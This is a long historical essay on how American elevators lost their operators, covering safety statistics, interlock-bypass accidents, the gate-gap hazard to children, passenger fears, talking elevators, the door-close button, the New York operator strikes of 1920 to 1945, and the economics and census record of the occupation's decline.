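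Smith (2024), in *Elevators*, a report on the American elevator industry, puts the number of trips at more than 20 billion a year. Twelve passenger deaths in 20 billion trips is about one death per 1.7 billion trips. But the number of trips is very uncertain. Live Science's *Despite Fatal NYC Accident, Elevators Still Safer than Stairs* uses 18 billion, while Canfield (2002), in *Child deaths blamed on elevator flaw*, an Associated Press investigation, cites a safety foundation's figure of 120 billion passengers, which would make the risk one in ten billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, with Smith reporting about 12,000 emergency-room visits a year, some of them for cuts and scrapes.

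New York's figures allow a rough comparison with the past. *How it can go wrong*, an article in the New York property magazine The Real Deal, counts at least 22 deaths in the city's passenger elevators or shafts from 2010 to about 2019. A city official told the magazine that New Yorkers take very roughly a billion elevator rides a year, which works out to one death in about 400 million rides.

The risk per elevator ride must have fallen a great deal since the early twentieth century. Manhattan's elevators killed about sixty people a year between 1907 and 1918. For the risk per ride to have been as low as it is now, people would have had to take about 25 billion rides a year, or nearly thirty a day for each of the borough's 2.3 million residents. The old count includes freight elevators, but even if only a quarter of the deaths happened on passenger elevators, the figure would still be about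 seven rides a day per resident.

The reason for the improvement is much harder to identify because several things changed between those dates. Owners installed interlocks, self-levelling machines and doors that reversed, cities inspected more, and operators disappeared. Interlocks probably caused much of the improvement, given the early evidence on them. The figures don't show whether removing operators made elevators safer or less safe.

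Reported accidents kept falling long after most operators were gone. The Real Deal reported 105 incidents in New York in 2007 and 42 in 2018. But the New York City Department of Buildings counted 505 from 2010 to 2014 alone, slightly more than the magazine's total for the whole period since 2010, so the definition of an incident may have changed.

### Deaths with the interlock bypassed

Bypassed interlocks still kill people, although the person who bypasses them is now usually a mechanic rather than an operator. In December 2011, an elevator at 285 Madison Avenue in New York shot upwards with its doors open as a 41-year-old woman was stepping in from the lobby, killing her. New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI and DOB Issue Findings in Investigation of Fatal Elevator Incident* (2012) explains that a mechanic had been using a jumper wire that morning, which bridges the safety circuit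 so that workers can move a car with its doors open. The rules allow this during repairs, provided someone removes the wire before passengers return. Investigators concluded that the circuit was apparently still bypassed when two passengers got in and pressed their buttons. The maintenance company had also put the elevator back into service without asking the city to inspect it.

A Houston hospital had a similar accident in 2003. OSHA's *Hazards of Improper Elevator Controller Wiring* (2004), a bulletin from the federal workplace safety agency, traces it to a wire that someone had reattached to the terminal next to the correct one, which bypassed the interlocks. The mechanics tested the elevator and returned it to service, and it ran for about 25 hours without a reported fault. Then it moved with its doors open and killed an employee who was trying to board.

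Manual control did not always prevent this kind of accident. OSHA's *Employee Killed in Fall When Stepped Into Empty Shaft* describes a man who ran a manually operated elevator to and from his eleventh-floor office. The car normally stayed where he had left it, and he had to bypass the interlock on the outer doors to get in. In July 1987 he stepped into an empty shaft and died in the fall.

New York eventually required elevators to check their own door circuits. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Changes to Elevator Door Monitoring System* (2016) gave owners until January 2020 to install a system that detects a faulty door-contact circuit and prevents the elevator from running automatically. An open door should break the circuit, so if current still flows, a contact has stuck or something is bridging it. Elevator World's *Deadline Approaches for 40,000 NYC Elevators* estimated that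 the rule affected up to 40,000 of the city's 65,000 elevators.

### A danger that push buttons made worse

On one type of elevator, an attendant would probably have prevented deaths that the interlock did not. Many older elevators have a folding gate on the car and a swinging door at the landing. If the gap between them is too wide, a child can stand in it and close the outer door. The interlock then locks that door, as it should, and the car is free to move. On a push-button elevator, anyone on another floor can call the car without knowing the child is there. An attendant at the gate would normally have seen the child.

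Engineers knew about this danger early on. *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children's Safety*, by Filippone and Koshak, traces limits on the gap in automatic passenger elevators to the American safety codes of 1931 and 1937. In 1931, Otis patented a cheap guard to fill the gap. *The Elevator Design Hazard That's Been Killing Children for Decades*, by Safety Research & Strategies, quotes a 1943 Otis memo about elevators whose owners had fitted a sloping shield at the bottom of the door. The memo warned that a child could still hang from the door hardware above the shield, and that anyone who then pressed a button "would cause a serious accident".

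The accidents continued. During a lawsuit in the early 1990s, Otis disclosed the names of 34 children killed or badly injured by such elevators in New Jersey and southern New York between 1983 and 1993. Canfield found at least nine deaths nationwide since 1976, but nobody kept a full count. One of the nine was Tucker Smith, aged eight, who died in 2001 at a hotel in Maine. Its 1929 elevator had been built for an attendant, and the gap was seven and a half inches wide. A maid upstairs pressed the call button while he was standing in the gap. Guards cost a few hundred dollars a door, and after his family's lawsuit Otis installed them for free on about 4,000 elevators.

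Home elevators can have the same gap. The code for private houses limited it to four inches until 1981, when the limit rose to five. In 2010, a three-year-old suffered brain damage in such a gap. Andrew Cash, a lawyer for the child's family, told Safety Research & Strategies that his side's research had not found the industry's reason for the extra inch.

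## Were passengers afraid, and what reassured them?

Some passengers in the 1950s were uneasy about riding without an operator, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and much of it could reflect either confusion or fear. There seems to be no survey from the time on how passengers felt. Building owners and manufacturers bought and sold products to put passengers at ease, which is the best evidence that they expected trouble.

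The best-known stories come from Gray. He told the radio reporter Steve Henn that people would walk into an empty car, look around, and walk straight out to ask where the operator was. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a 2015 NPR report prompted by self-driving cars, Henn linked this reaction to the automatic elevators of 1900 and added that "people hated it". But Gray told Goldstein (2024), in an interview for *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior*, that the stories took place at Lever House, a glass office tower that opened in New York in the 1950s, and that people "got over that pretty quickly".

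The later date makes more sense. In 1900, push-button elevators ran mainly in private houses and small apartment buildings, where most riders would have known that there was no operator. Visitors to Lever House were used to telling a uniformed attendant which floor they wanted. Some of those who stepped back out may have been frightened, and others may have assumed that the attendant was temporarily away. It would help to know whether they then took the stairs or got back in and pressed a button. Gray calls the stories documented, but he didn't say in either interview how many people stepped out.

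Henn also treats the fear of riding without an operator and the older fear of hanging from a cable as the same fear. The older one had probably faded long before elevators lost their operators. The American Historical Association's *elevator sounds* suggests that regulation, safety measures and everyday use gradually convinced people that the car would not plunge.

The strongest statement from the time that the public was wary is in The New Yorker, which reported in 1954 that the public "remains leery of" self-service elevators. The article, much of which Gray reprints in Elevator World, described a Westinghouse product meant to overcome this wariness, so the reporter may well have heard about the wariness from Westinghouse. The reprinted passages give no figures and describe no frightened passengers. The writer preferred a talking machine to a talking operator, because the machine would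 never stop to tell a joke or sell sweepstakes tickets.

Engineers and elevator staff complained about problems other than passengers' fear. Charles Lerch, who invented the flashing "OUT" sign, wrote in his 1953 patent application that automatic elevators were "rapidly increasing in popularity" and that the important problem was congestion at the doors. He had a reason to emphasize congestion, since he was trying to patent a remedy for it. But the operators whom The Philadelphia Inquirer interviewed in 1952 had no product to promote, and according to Elevator World they complained about riders who pushed the up button when they wanted to go down.

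The best picture of ordinary riders comes from a Mayo Clinic staff newsletter of November 1954. *GS Demonstrates ‘Don’ts’ for Use of Staff Elevators* (1954) criticized employees for how they used the automatic elevators in a new building. They pressed both call buttons, hoping to get a car sooner, and extra floor buttons to hurry the doors. They got into cars going the wrong way and then complained at every stop. One photograph showed an employee bracing a foot, an arm and a hand against the closing doors for a friend sprinting down the corridor. The maintenance man promised perhaps 15 per cent better service if people stopped doing these things.

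These riders held automatic doors open with their feet, which shows impatience rather than fear. The newsletter is a limited sample, because staff used the same elevators every day and would have learned quickly, and anyone too nervous to ride wouldn't have been in the photographs. Still, together with the trade articles, it suggests that confusion and bad habits were more common than terror. By 1963 some young women in New York would not board an empty car, according to Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), but they were afraid of crime, not the machinery.

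### Operators in cars that could run themselves

Owners' expectation that passengers would be afraid is easier to document than the fear itself. The New Yorker reported that owners kept operators in automatic cars until tenants became "brave enough." This precaution was expensive because owners paid the operators' wages on top of the cost of the automatic equipment. Elevator World likewise attributes operators' continued employment partly to the sense of security they gave riders and partly to work that still needed doing. Some owners may have kept operators for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a union contract.

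The practice was a flawed way to make tenants braver, because tenants who never pressed the buttons did not get used to pressing them. An owner also could not find out whether they were ready without taking the operator away. A cautious owner could have done this in stages, for example by leaving one car unattended in mid-afternoon and watching whether people avoided it. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

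The operator was also the person in charge of the car. Gray suggested to Goldstein that without one, passengers became a group of strangers fending for themselves, and that this is one reason many people still find elevators awkward. He said the idea had only just occurred to him, so it is a conjecture. If he is right, some of the unease had little to do with safety, and safety devices would not have relieved it.

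### Talking elevators

Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in the summer of 1954 in the National Distillers Building in New York, where one of the ten automatic elevators talked. The New Yorker's reporter tried to provoke every message, with these results:

| What set it off | What the loudspeaker played |
|---|---|
| A passenger got in and pressed nothing | "Press your floor button, please!", repeated after a pause |
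| The car stopped at a landing | "Going up!" or "Going down!" |
| Someone held the door | "Release the door, please!" |
| Someone pressed the red emergency button | An explanation that the button had stopped the car, and how to reset it |

If a mechanical fault stopped the car, another message would explain that a protective device had stopped it and ask the passenger to ring the alarm bell for the engineer.

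Other journalists reported different wordings. In Popular Science's version, the recording told passengers after an emergency stop that they could talk to an engineer through the speaker. Gray thinks that the reporters may have taken careless notes or that Westinghouse was trying out different messages. By 1960, according to a handbook that Gray quotes, most installations had six messages, including "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation."

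A machine in the elevator machine room played the recordings from magnetic tape and sent the sound down the car's control cables to a hidden loudspeaker. Otis used a rotating drum for its rival system, "Elevoice", which it showed to building owners and managers in Cincinnati in June 1955. A magnetic sleeve around the drum carried a separate track for each message. The drum turned once every three seconds, roughly the length of a message, which is enough for seven or eight words at an ordinary speaking pace.

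Elevoice announced the floor at each stop, suggested that people press their buttons and step back, and warned them about the door only if they were delaying it. Otis told customers the recording could also list a department store's merchandise or an office building's tenants, in the voice of a Bostonian, an Atlantan or a film actress.

Almost all of these messages replaced something an operator used to say, such as which way the car was going, where it had stopped or what to do next. Engineering News-Record described Elevoice as a device to "eliminate confusion" in the change from attended to automatic elevators. Only the message about a fault addressed fear directly, and it also told passengers to ring the bell. Clear instructions can calm people too, so the voice may have reassured passengers mostly by telling them which button to press.

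Henn calls the elevator's recorded voice soothing. The New Yorker's reporter heard "well-bred impatience" and a "commanding tone", although Gray doubts that the recording, made by an NBC announcer, conveyed either. The tone didn't make anyone safer, and there is no evidence that a gentle voice worked better than a curt one. A New Yorker reader wrote that two lifts at Goodge Street station in London had talked "for years". A bell rang, a recording said "Stand clear" very loudly, the passengers jumped, and the gate slammed, but Londoners evidently still used the lifts.

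The New Yorker expected owners to silence the voices once tenants were used to pressing buttons. Talking elevators were a novelty again by 1981, when The Christian Science Monitor's *"Excuse me," said the elevator as its door brushed me* described an Otis model whose computer could speak 111 words. Today the voice has a purpose besides reassurance, which is to tell blind passengers where they are. American accessibility rules require a spoken announcement of stops or another audible signal, as Elevator World's *Know Your ADA* explains.

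### The red button and the telephone

Henn calls the red stop button "the biggest calming device ever invented" and lists it among the changes that won passengers over after the 1945 strike. But the button was not new, since Otis's 1925 design for passenger-run cars already had a safety switch beside the floor buttons. Goldstein asked Gray whether manufacturers had added any buttons to make people feel better, and Gray knew of none.

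The button did stop the car, which could matter a great deal if a passenger's scarf had caught in the door. It may also have comforted people, but they later managed without it. The Florida Administrative Code allows an openly accessible stop switch in a passenger car with solid walls only if the elevator dates from before 14 May 1979. In newer cars of that kind, the switch needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. Freight cars and passenger cars with openings in their walls must still have a stop switch. That distinction makes sense if the worry is that someone will reach through the wall and touch something moving. Pressing the button between floors in a closed car mostly strands people.

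Elevator telephones are even older, and the first ones were for operators. Elevator World's *Elevator Telephony* traces them to the Park Row Building in New York, which opened in 1899 with telephones in its ten cars. If a car broke down, the operator touched a button that rang an alarm in the engineer's office and showed the car's number. The building's superintendent wrote in 1902 that people rarely needed the telephones, but that having them added "not a little to the sense of security" of the passengers. So half a century before owners removed the operators, they knew that a working safety device could also reassure people.

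The telephone mattered more when there was no operator aboard. The 1937 edition of the American elevator safety code required every automatic elevator to have either a telephone or an alarm that people outside the shaft could hear. An elevator without a telephone permanently connected to an exchange could run only while an engineer, electrician or janitor was on the premises. An apartment house with only an alarm bell therefore had to shut down its elevator when the janitor went out. The rule was meant to ensure that somebody would answer, which a passenger could not check by looking at the alarm button.

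### Children and grandmothers

Manufacturers also tried to reassure people before they reached the elevator. Gray told Henn about early advertisements in which children pushed the buttons and a grandmother rode in the car. Henn presents them as a response to the strike, but Otis had already used a picture of a small girl reaching for a button in 1902, when it was selling to households. The picture shows that an elevator is easy to use but not that it is safe, and the passengers who died in the gap between the two doors of push-button elevators were children.

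Other advertisements were aimed at the people who bought elevators. In July 1926, Otis told readers of The Architectural Forum that push-button transportation was "Safer and surer than human hands and heads", as Gray recounts in Elevator World. The advertisement compared the new elevators to the dial telephone, which let people place calls without an operator. But the advertised product was signal control, and those elevators still had operators.

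Otis later used the language of good manners to advertise a real safety device, promising in its announcement of the electronic door that the doors would "politely and obediently reverse" before touching anyone.

### Protection, instruction or reassurance?

Protection and reassurance are easy to confuse because one device can provide both. A device protects passengers if it would still be useful when all of them were calm, and it reassures them if it would still comfort a nervous passenger after someone had secretly disconnected it. A telephone passes both tests, although a disconnected one would reassure passengers only until someone tried to call.

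| Feature | Use to a calm passenger | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Doors that reverse | Prevents injuries | Working protection |
| Red stop button | Stops the car in an emergency | Protection and reassurance |
| Telephone or speaker | Brings help to a stalled car | Protection and reassurance |
| "Press your floor button" | Explains what to do | Instruction |
| "Be calm" | None | Reassurance |
| Tone of the recorded voice | None | Reassurance |
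| Operator in an automatic car | Helps at the doors and in a breakdown | Mostly reassurance, some protection |
| Pictures of children and grandmothers | Shows that the buttons are easy to use | Mostly reassurance |

### The door-close button

Many people believe that the door-close button in elevators is fake. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* repeated this, based on a 2016 New York Times article. Karen Penafiel, head of the elevator industry's trade association, had told the Times that working buttons disappeared for ordinary riders after the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. She reasoned that elevators last about 25 years, so owners must have replaced or refurbished most of the older ones. But the Times noted that no figures existed for how many buttons still worked.

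She gave a different account in *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?* (2018), by San Francisco's ABC7 News. She denied that the button was a placebo and explained that it works fully once a required waiting time is over.

The second account fits the rules better. Crawford (2023), in *the door close button*, works through them. When a car answers a call from a landing, the doors must not start to close until a slow walker has had time to reach them. The minimum time is

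T = D / 1.5

where T is in seconds, counted from the signal that the car is coming, and D is the distance in feet to the middle of the doorway from a point five feet in front of the farthest call button. If D is 15 feet, the doors cannot start to close for ten seconds, whatever anyone presses. Owners usually want the doors to close as soon as the rules allow. If the controller is set to close them after ten seconds anyway, the button never has a chance to do anything.

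Hospitals leave elevator doors open longer so that staff can move beds. In two hospitals where the doors normally stayed open for nearly 20 seconds, Crawford waited about ten seconds and pressed the door-close button, and the doors closed promptly. Two hospitals are a small sample, but fire service also gives reason to doubt that most of the buttons are disconnected. Firefighters need the button because the doors do not close automatically in that mode, which inspectors test. Crawford traces the popular figure of 80 per cent to a remark by the curator of an elevator museum on a 2014 radio programme. When Goldstein asked whether the button works, Gray said that it does.

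So the door-close button is a working control that a later rule made mostly useless to passengers, not a placebo installed to soothe them. New York's pedestrian crossing buttons are a clearer case of a control that remained after it lost its function. They worked until the city centralized control of its traffic lights, and the city then left many in place because removing them would have cost over a million dollars. Someone who presses one still gets a walk signal eventually, and someone who presses the door-close button too early still sees the doors close, so neither can easily tell whether the press made any difference.

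## Why did the change take fifty years, and did the strikes decide it?

The usual explanation for the delay is that passengers were afraid of driverless elevators until a strike forced the change. In Henn's version, people hated them from 1900 until New York's operators walked out in 1945 and building owners "demanded a change". Fortune (2024) went further in an article about a dockworkers' strike, saying that thousands of operators struck in the early 1900s against the buttons themselves and that the technology met roughly fifty years of resistance. Changing Lanes, a newsletter about automated vehicles, repeats the story more cautiously ("the story goes") and puts the gap at 25 years.

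At least two other causes are possible: the machines may not have been good enough for office towers, or operators may have been too cheap to be worth replacing. These explanations predict different things. If fear held automatic elevators back, people should have avoided them wherever owners installed them. If the technology wasn't ready, it should have spread in small buildings before tall ones. If cost was the reason, owners should have switched as wages rose. And if the 1945 strike decided it, orders should have jumped soon afterwards, with New York in the lead.

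### Strikes over pay, 1920 to 1936

New York's operators struck repeatedly. In every strike with a surviving list of demands, they wanted better pay, shorter hours or union recognition, and none of the lists includes a demand about push buttons.

In April 1920 the union reported that 17,000 operators were on strike, a number The New York Times put in its headline. Tenants and firemen ran some of the cars. W. T. Ropes, a spokesman for the building managers, said a replacement could learn the job within several hours. But the Times reported that several people died in accidents in cars without trained operators. Within a week more than 5,000 strikers had gone back to work under about 200 agreements with individual managers.

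Those deaths help explain a detail often repeated in the popular story. The Health Care Blog quotes Henry Greenidge, who wrote that during the 1945 strike the public "refused to go near the controls" despite having watched operators work the levers many times. Their refusal was sensible given what had happened in 1920, but it is poor evidence of how they would have felt in a car that had buttons and stopped by itself.

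Building workers founded Local 32B, the union that ran the later strikes, in April 1934. That November they asked for $25 a week and a forty-hour week, and struck in Manhattan's garment district. Tabloids had imagined typists fainting on the stairs. *Our History*, by the union's successor, SEIU 32BJ, puts the strike at about 400 buildings, while *SKYSCRAPER STRIKE ENDS* (1934), a news report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, puts it at roughly 250. Both report that the union won.

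The following February, the union called out workers in 200 tall buildings and then agreed to a truce, according to Papers Past's *NEW YORK STRIKE*. In March 1936 it called a much larger strike, which lasted two weeks. Wanganui Chronicle's *NEW YORK STRIKE ENDS* (1936) reported that more than 10,000 strikers went back to 2,500 buildings, with wages and hours sent to arbitration. The union had to drop its demand that all the buildings employ only union members.

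The 1936 strike reached apartment houses too. Tudor City Confidential's *Tudor City PARALYZED!* (2018), a local history of a Manhattan apartment complex with about 50 elevators, says the strikers demanded $8 more a month and a 48-hour week instead of 54. The Board of Health worried about old and sick people stranded upstairs. But the strike had begun elsewhere in the city a week earlier, so the complex's owners had time to hire a skeleton crew of non-union operators. A landlord with some warning of a strike could therefore hire replacements, which cost much less than installing new elevators.

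### Six days in September 1945

On 24 September 1945, three weeks after the end of the Second World War, 15,000 workers in commercial buildings walked out. In *Working-Class New York*, the labour historian Joshua Freeman traces the strike to a long dispute over whether the owners would accept contract terms that a War Labor Board panel had recommended. The strikers included doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators. More than 1.5 million people stayed at home or milled about in the streets, and mail deliveries stopped.

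On the fifth day, the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *LIFT WORKERS’ STRIKE* (1945). Freeman credits Governor Thomas Dewey, who pressed both sides into a truce and appointed the arbitrator. The arbitrator's terms favoured the strikers. According to the union's history, the settlement also included a ten-year peace agreement and a policy against discrimination.

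Henn and Gizmodo both report that the strike cost New York $100 million in lost taxes, but Freeman gives $100 million as the estimated loss to the economy. He separately reports that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. That comes to $48 million over six days, and some of it was probably only delayed.

Operatorless elevators would only partly have kept the city working during the 1945 strike. A quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because of what Freeman calls an "unwritten law" that union members respect picket lines, and they would presumably have stayed out even if the elevators had been running. The men who tended the boilers were also on strike. An owner who wanted protection from another strike like this one needed to break the sympathy between unions. Parziale (2021), in a master's thesis on the strike, argues that employers saw this solidarity as a grave threat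 and secured the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which targeted sympathy strikes, secondary boycotts and mass picketing.

The peace agreement also fits poorly with the popular story. If it held for its full term, it ran until 1955, so office owners began buying operatorless elevators during the years when they had least reason to expect another strike. They may have been preparing for it to expire, but Henn offers no order, letter or board minute showing that owners bought because of the 1945 strike.

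### The Bronx in 1936

The best evidence on fear comes from a count of New York's elevators nine years before the strike. Shortly after the 1936 walkout, Bernstein's New York Times article *VERTICAL TRAFFIC*, which a New Zealand paper reprinted, listed the passenger elevators in each borough.

| Borough | Passenger elevators | Automatic, without operators |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 20,680 | Unclear |
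| Brooklyn | 2,561 | Not given |
| Bronx | 1,675 | Nearly 60 per cent |
| Queens | 950 | Probably 800 |
| Richmond (Staten Island) | 61 | Not given |

The Queens figure is misprinted and should most likely be 800. The reprint lists 11,000 automatic elevators for Manhattan, which would be more than half of the borough's passenger elevators, yet the same sentence describes Manhattan as depending mainly on operators. That number is either another misprint or a count that includes freight elevators.

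No general refusal to ride without an operator lasted from 1900 to 1945. About 1,800 automatic elevators were running in the Bronx and Queens alone, and if the Queens reading is right, they made up about two thirds of the passenger elevators in those boroughs. Residents of Bronx apartment houses would have had trouble avoiding them. Some fear could have survived among visitors to Manhattan offices, because they didn't use the same car every day and learn it as residents did.

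Bernstein's own explanation for Manhattan was that the modern automatic elevator was designed for private houses and small apartment buildings and was "not suited to skyscrapers". He also thought the spread of automatic elevators was making people less likely to be marooned in tall buildings. So New Yorkers had already seen that automation was a defence against strikes, nearly a decade before the strike that supposedly gave owners the idea. But they lacked an automatic elevator that could work in the buildings where a strike hurt most.

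### Office towers after the strike

The Universal Pictures Building on Park Avenue opened in 1947, two years after the strike. It had 22 storeys and eight Otis elevators with the latest electronic controls. Time magazine explained that a visitor only had to touch a call button, not push it, and the next car would stop at that floor automatically. Inside the car, an operator worked the doors with an electronic button. If the strike had convinced New York's landlords to get rid of operators, and a suitable machine had been on sale, this expensive new building would have been an obvious place to install it.

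Automatic doors seem to have been the missing part. Nichols, in the timeline that The Health Care Blog quotes, dates them to 1948. The first big operatorless installation followed in 1950, in Dallas rather than strike-bound New York, and New Orleans came next. Dallas and New Orleans are not known for elevator strikes, and neither are Evanston, Illinois, or Rochester, Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic had automatic elevators by 1954.

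The strike may have sped up the engineering. Otis's largest market had just shut down for a week, and five years is about long enough to turn a customer's complaint into a product. Otis's order books from the late 1940s could show whether it did, but nobody seems to have published them. A mid-1950s report on automation by the U.S. Congress only listed electronically controlled skyscraper elevators among subjects it might have studied with more time.

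"Fifty years" is also misleading because it includes periods when different parts of the technology were still missing. Until 1925, strangers could not share an automatic car efficiently, and until about 1950, busy towers still lacked safe automatic doors and group dispatching. Only the ten or fifteen years of delay after that need a human explanation.

### What an operator cost

In 1927 an Otis engineer estimated that two apartment-house elevators needed four operators, who would cost $4,000 a year, or $1,000 each. According to Elevator World, about 37 per cent of American workers earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a year in 1920, so operators were at the low-paid end of the labour market.

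By 1963 they were much more expensive. A news item dated 29 November 1963, which Real Time 1960s reproduces without naming the newspaper, describes the Empire State Building's plans. The building employed 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its managers intended to spend $2 million on 58 automatic cars by the end of 1965, dismiss 65 operators, and recover the cost within five years. To do that, they had to save at least

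$2,000,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 65 ≈ $6,150 per operator per year.

The $6,150 would have covered more than take-home pay, since an employer also saves on things like pensions, uniforms and holiday cover. The calculation leaves out interest and any change in maintenance costs.

Consumer prices rose by roughly three quarters between 1927 and 1963, so the 1927 operator cost about $1,750 a year in 1963 money. If the Empire State Building's operators had still cost that much, replacing 65 of them would have saved about $114,000 a year, and the new elevators would have taken more than 17 years to pay for themselves. The comparison is rough because an apartment-house operator in 1927 and a skyscraper operator in 1963 had somewhat different jobs, but the difference between 17 years and five is large enough to change a landlord's decision.

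In a new building, Otis's Autotronic system added only 2½ per cent to the cost of installation. At the price of about $34,500 a car that the Empire State Building paid, that would be roughly $860, or about seven weeks of one operator's cost. The prices come from different years and different kinds of job, but no reasonable correction would make the added cost a serious obstacle. Owners of new office towers in the 1950s therefore had almost no financial reason to buy elevators that needed an operator. Owners of existing towers, by contrast, would have to tear out working machinery. The Empire State Building opened in 1931 with the most advanced elevators of the time and kept them for more than thirty years.

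That accounts for much of the delay after 1950, but not all of it. Owners were still putting operators in new automatic cars when The New Yorker looked into the matter in 1954, probably because passengers were afraid or owners expected them to be. A uniformed attendant may also have added to a building's prestige. The expense of keeping operators would explain why the practice did not last long.

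The strikes also encouraged automation by raising wages, which was probably their most important effect on the change. The 1945 arbitrator favoured the strikers, and each settlement that raised operators' pay shortened the time an automatic elevator took to pay for itself. Higher wages would have had this effect even if no landlord had feared another walkout. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the union, because American wages in general rose a great deal over those decades.

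### Counting the operators

If people had been replacing operators ever since the first push-button elevator, the occupation should have stagnated early in the century. It grew instead. These are the national figures in U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*:

| Year | Elevator operators in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
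| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 (94,000 on the classification used for 1960) |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The number of operators rose more than sevenfold while engineers were automating levelling, stopping and the sorting of calls. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) explains such cases by distinguishing between automating some of an occupation's tasks and automating all of them. Machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers increased, because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. Something similar may have happened with elevators, since faster cars made tall buildings more useful and each new car still needed someone to start it and close the doors. Cities would have grown anyway, so automation can't account for the whole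 increase in operators.

Once machines could do the remaining tasks, the jobs disappeared quickly. Bessen traced what happened to the 271 occupations in the 1950 census by 2010. Many had disappeared because demand fell or a technology became obsolete, as with boarding-house keepers and telegraph operators. Elevator operator was the only occupation whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation.

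Even that case was partly self-service, which Bessen treats separately from automation because it can move work without reducing it, as when an airline check-in kiosk shifts work from the ticket agent to the traveller. Passengers who pressed their own floor buttons were doing a small part of the operator's old job without pay. Elevator World similarly describes passengers in the 1950s changing from passive to active participants who had to learn new habits. Some of what looked like resistance to a machine may have been people learning this new task.

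The census counts do not support the idea that 1945 was the turning point. The country had more operators in 1950 than in 1940, and the steepest fall came in the 1960s. A census taken every ten years could miss a peak in 1945 and a small decline afterwards, but not a rush to automate.

New York's figures give the strike theory more support. Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, said in 1963 that the number of operators in the city had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, a drop of 71 per cent. Assuming a steady decline between the 1960 and 1970 censuses, there were about 65,000 operators nationwide in 1963, about 31 per cent fewer than in 1950. By these figures, 25,000 of the roughly 29,000 operator jobs lost nationwide between 1950 and 1963 were in New York, the city with the strongest operators' union.

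Shortman was giving a reporter round numbers, and a union president may count differently from a census-taker. New York also had more office towers than anywhere else, and automatic elevators paid best in towers that were new or under renovation. But even if his figures are far off, the city probably did automate faster than the rest of the country, likely in part because its operators were expensive and well organized. So labour conflict affected the pace in New York after 1950, mostly by making operators cost more. Little happened in office towers before then because the technology wasn't ready. Fear probably kept operators in some automatic cars for a few extra years.

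### Who gained and who lost

Automation saved building owners a large amount every year. At the Empire State Building's rate, 25,000 fewer operators would save about $150 million a year across the city. This is likely too high, because many of those operators worked in apartment houses and probably cost less. The 1945 strike caused an estimated one-time loss of $100 million, or about $170 million in 1963 prices. That loss fell largely on the tenants' businesses and their workers, while landlords presumably went on collecting rent. The yearly savings would therefore have given landlords a stronger reason to automate than the strike did.

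Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to elevator operators after they lost their jobs. The closest evidence is about telephone operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares American cities that switched to mechanical exchanges at different times to measure the effect on young women, for whom operating a switchboard had been a common job. Later generations of young women were no less likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew to replace the lost ones. But ten years after the switch, women who had been operators at the time were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

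Elevator operators may have fared better or worse than that. Their job took longer to disappear, so some could retire before their building converted, and large buildings also had work for porters and doormen. But skill at stopping a car level with the floor was useless in any other trade. Shortman predicted in 1963 that the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade. His union, Local 32B, outlasted the occupation. Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008) records that it had 42,801 members in 1976, more than any other local in its parent union.

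## What rules replaced the operator, and what was lost when operators left?

The law did little to protect operators' jobs. New York and other places required a competent operator in most passenger elevators but exempted automatic ones, so an owner could legally dismiss the operator by switching to an automatic elevator.

Section 27-1005 of the New York City Administrative Code requires a "designated competent operator" to be in charge of any power-driven elevator that rises more than one storey. The operator must be at least 18, have no serious physical or mental defects, and have received instruction. These requirements don't apply to automatic elevators or continuous-pressure elevators, which move only while somebody holds a button down. An undated local ordinance from New York State, on the municipal-law website eCode360, requires operators to have "reliable and industrious habits" but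 also exempts "full automatic push-button elevators".

Whether a car counted as automatic depended on who could start it. New York City's 1938 definitions classed an elevator as automatic if anyone could start it by briefly pressing a button in the car or on a landing, and it then stopped by itself at the matching floor. A signal-control car did not qualify, because only a switch inside the car could start it. Under rules like these, an owner would have needed an operator for only one of Otis's two 1925 designs, even though they shared most of their machinery.

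The definition included nothing about building height, crowd size or accident record, so cars in a four-storey apartment house and a forty-storey tower could both qualify. That is probably why New York's office owners needed no new permission in the 1950s, since Bronx tenants had been running automatic elevators for years.

A car with buttons and no interlocks would also have met the definition, so passengers depended on separate rules about equipment. The same article of the city's code defined the interlock, which required the landing door to be locked shut, and two other devices. An electric contact kept the car from leaving while the car door was more than an inch and a half open, and a stop switch cut the power independently of the ordinary controls.

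It isn't clear whether operators' unions ever sought a law requiring an attendant in every elevator, including automatic ones. Their surviving strike demands concern pay, hours and recognition. By 1963 their president in New York was predicting that the job would disappear within a decade, which suggests he wasn't pursuing such a law. If a union did campaign for one in New York City, it failed, since the city's code exempts automatic elevators.

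### The national safety code

Most equipment rules came from a model code, which has no legal force until a city or state adopts it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the first edition in 1921, and engineers have called it the A17 code since the second edition in 1925. San Francisco, Boston and New York had already written their own rules, based largely on field experience and accident reports, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021). Sumka estimated in *Presently, Elevators Are Not Safe in Fire Emergencies* that the United States had about 14,000 local codes, most of which followed A17 with some deviations.

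Elevator companies helped write the code but did not control it. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1* reports that nobody on the committee responsible for the 1921 edition had a direct connection with the industry, although 24 of the 55 other participants did. In 1925 the industry held nine of the 37 seats.

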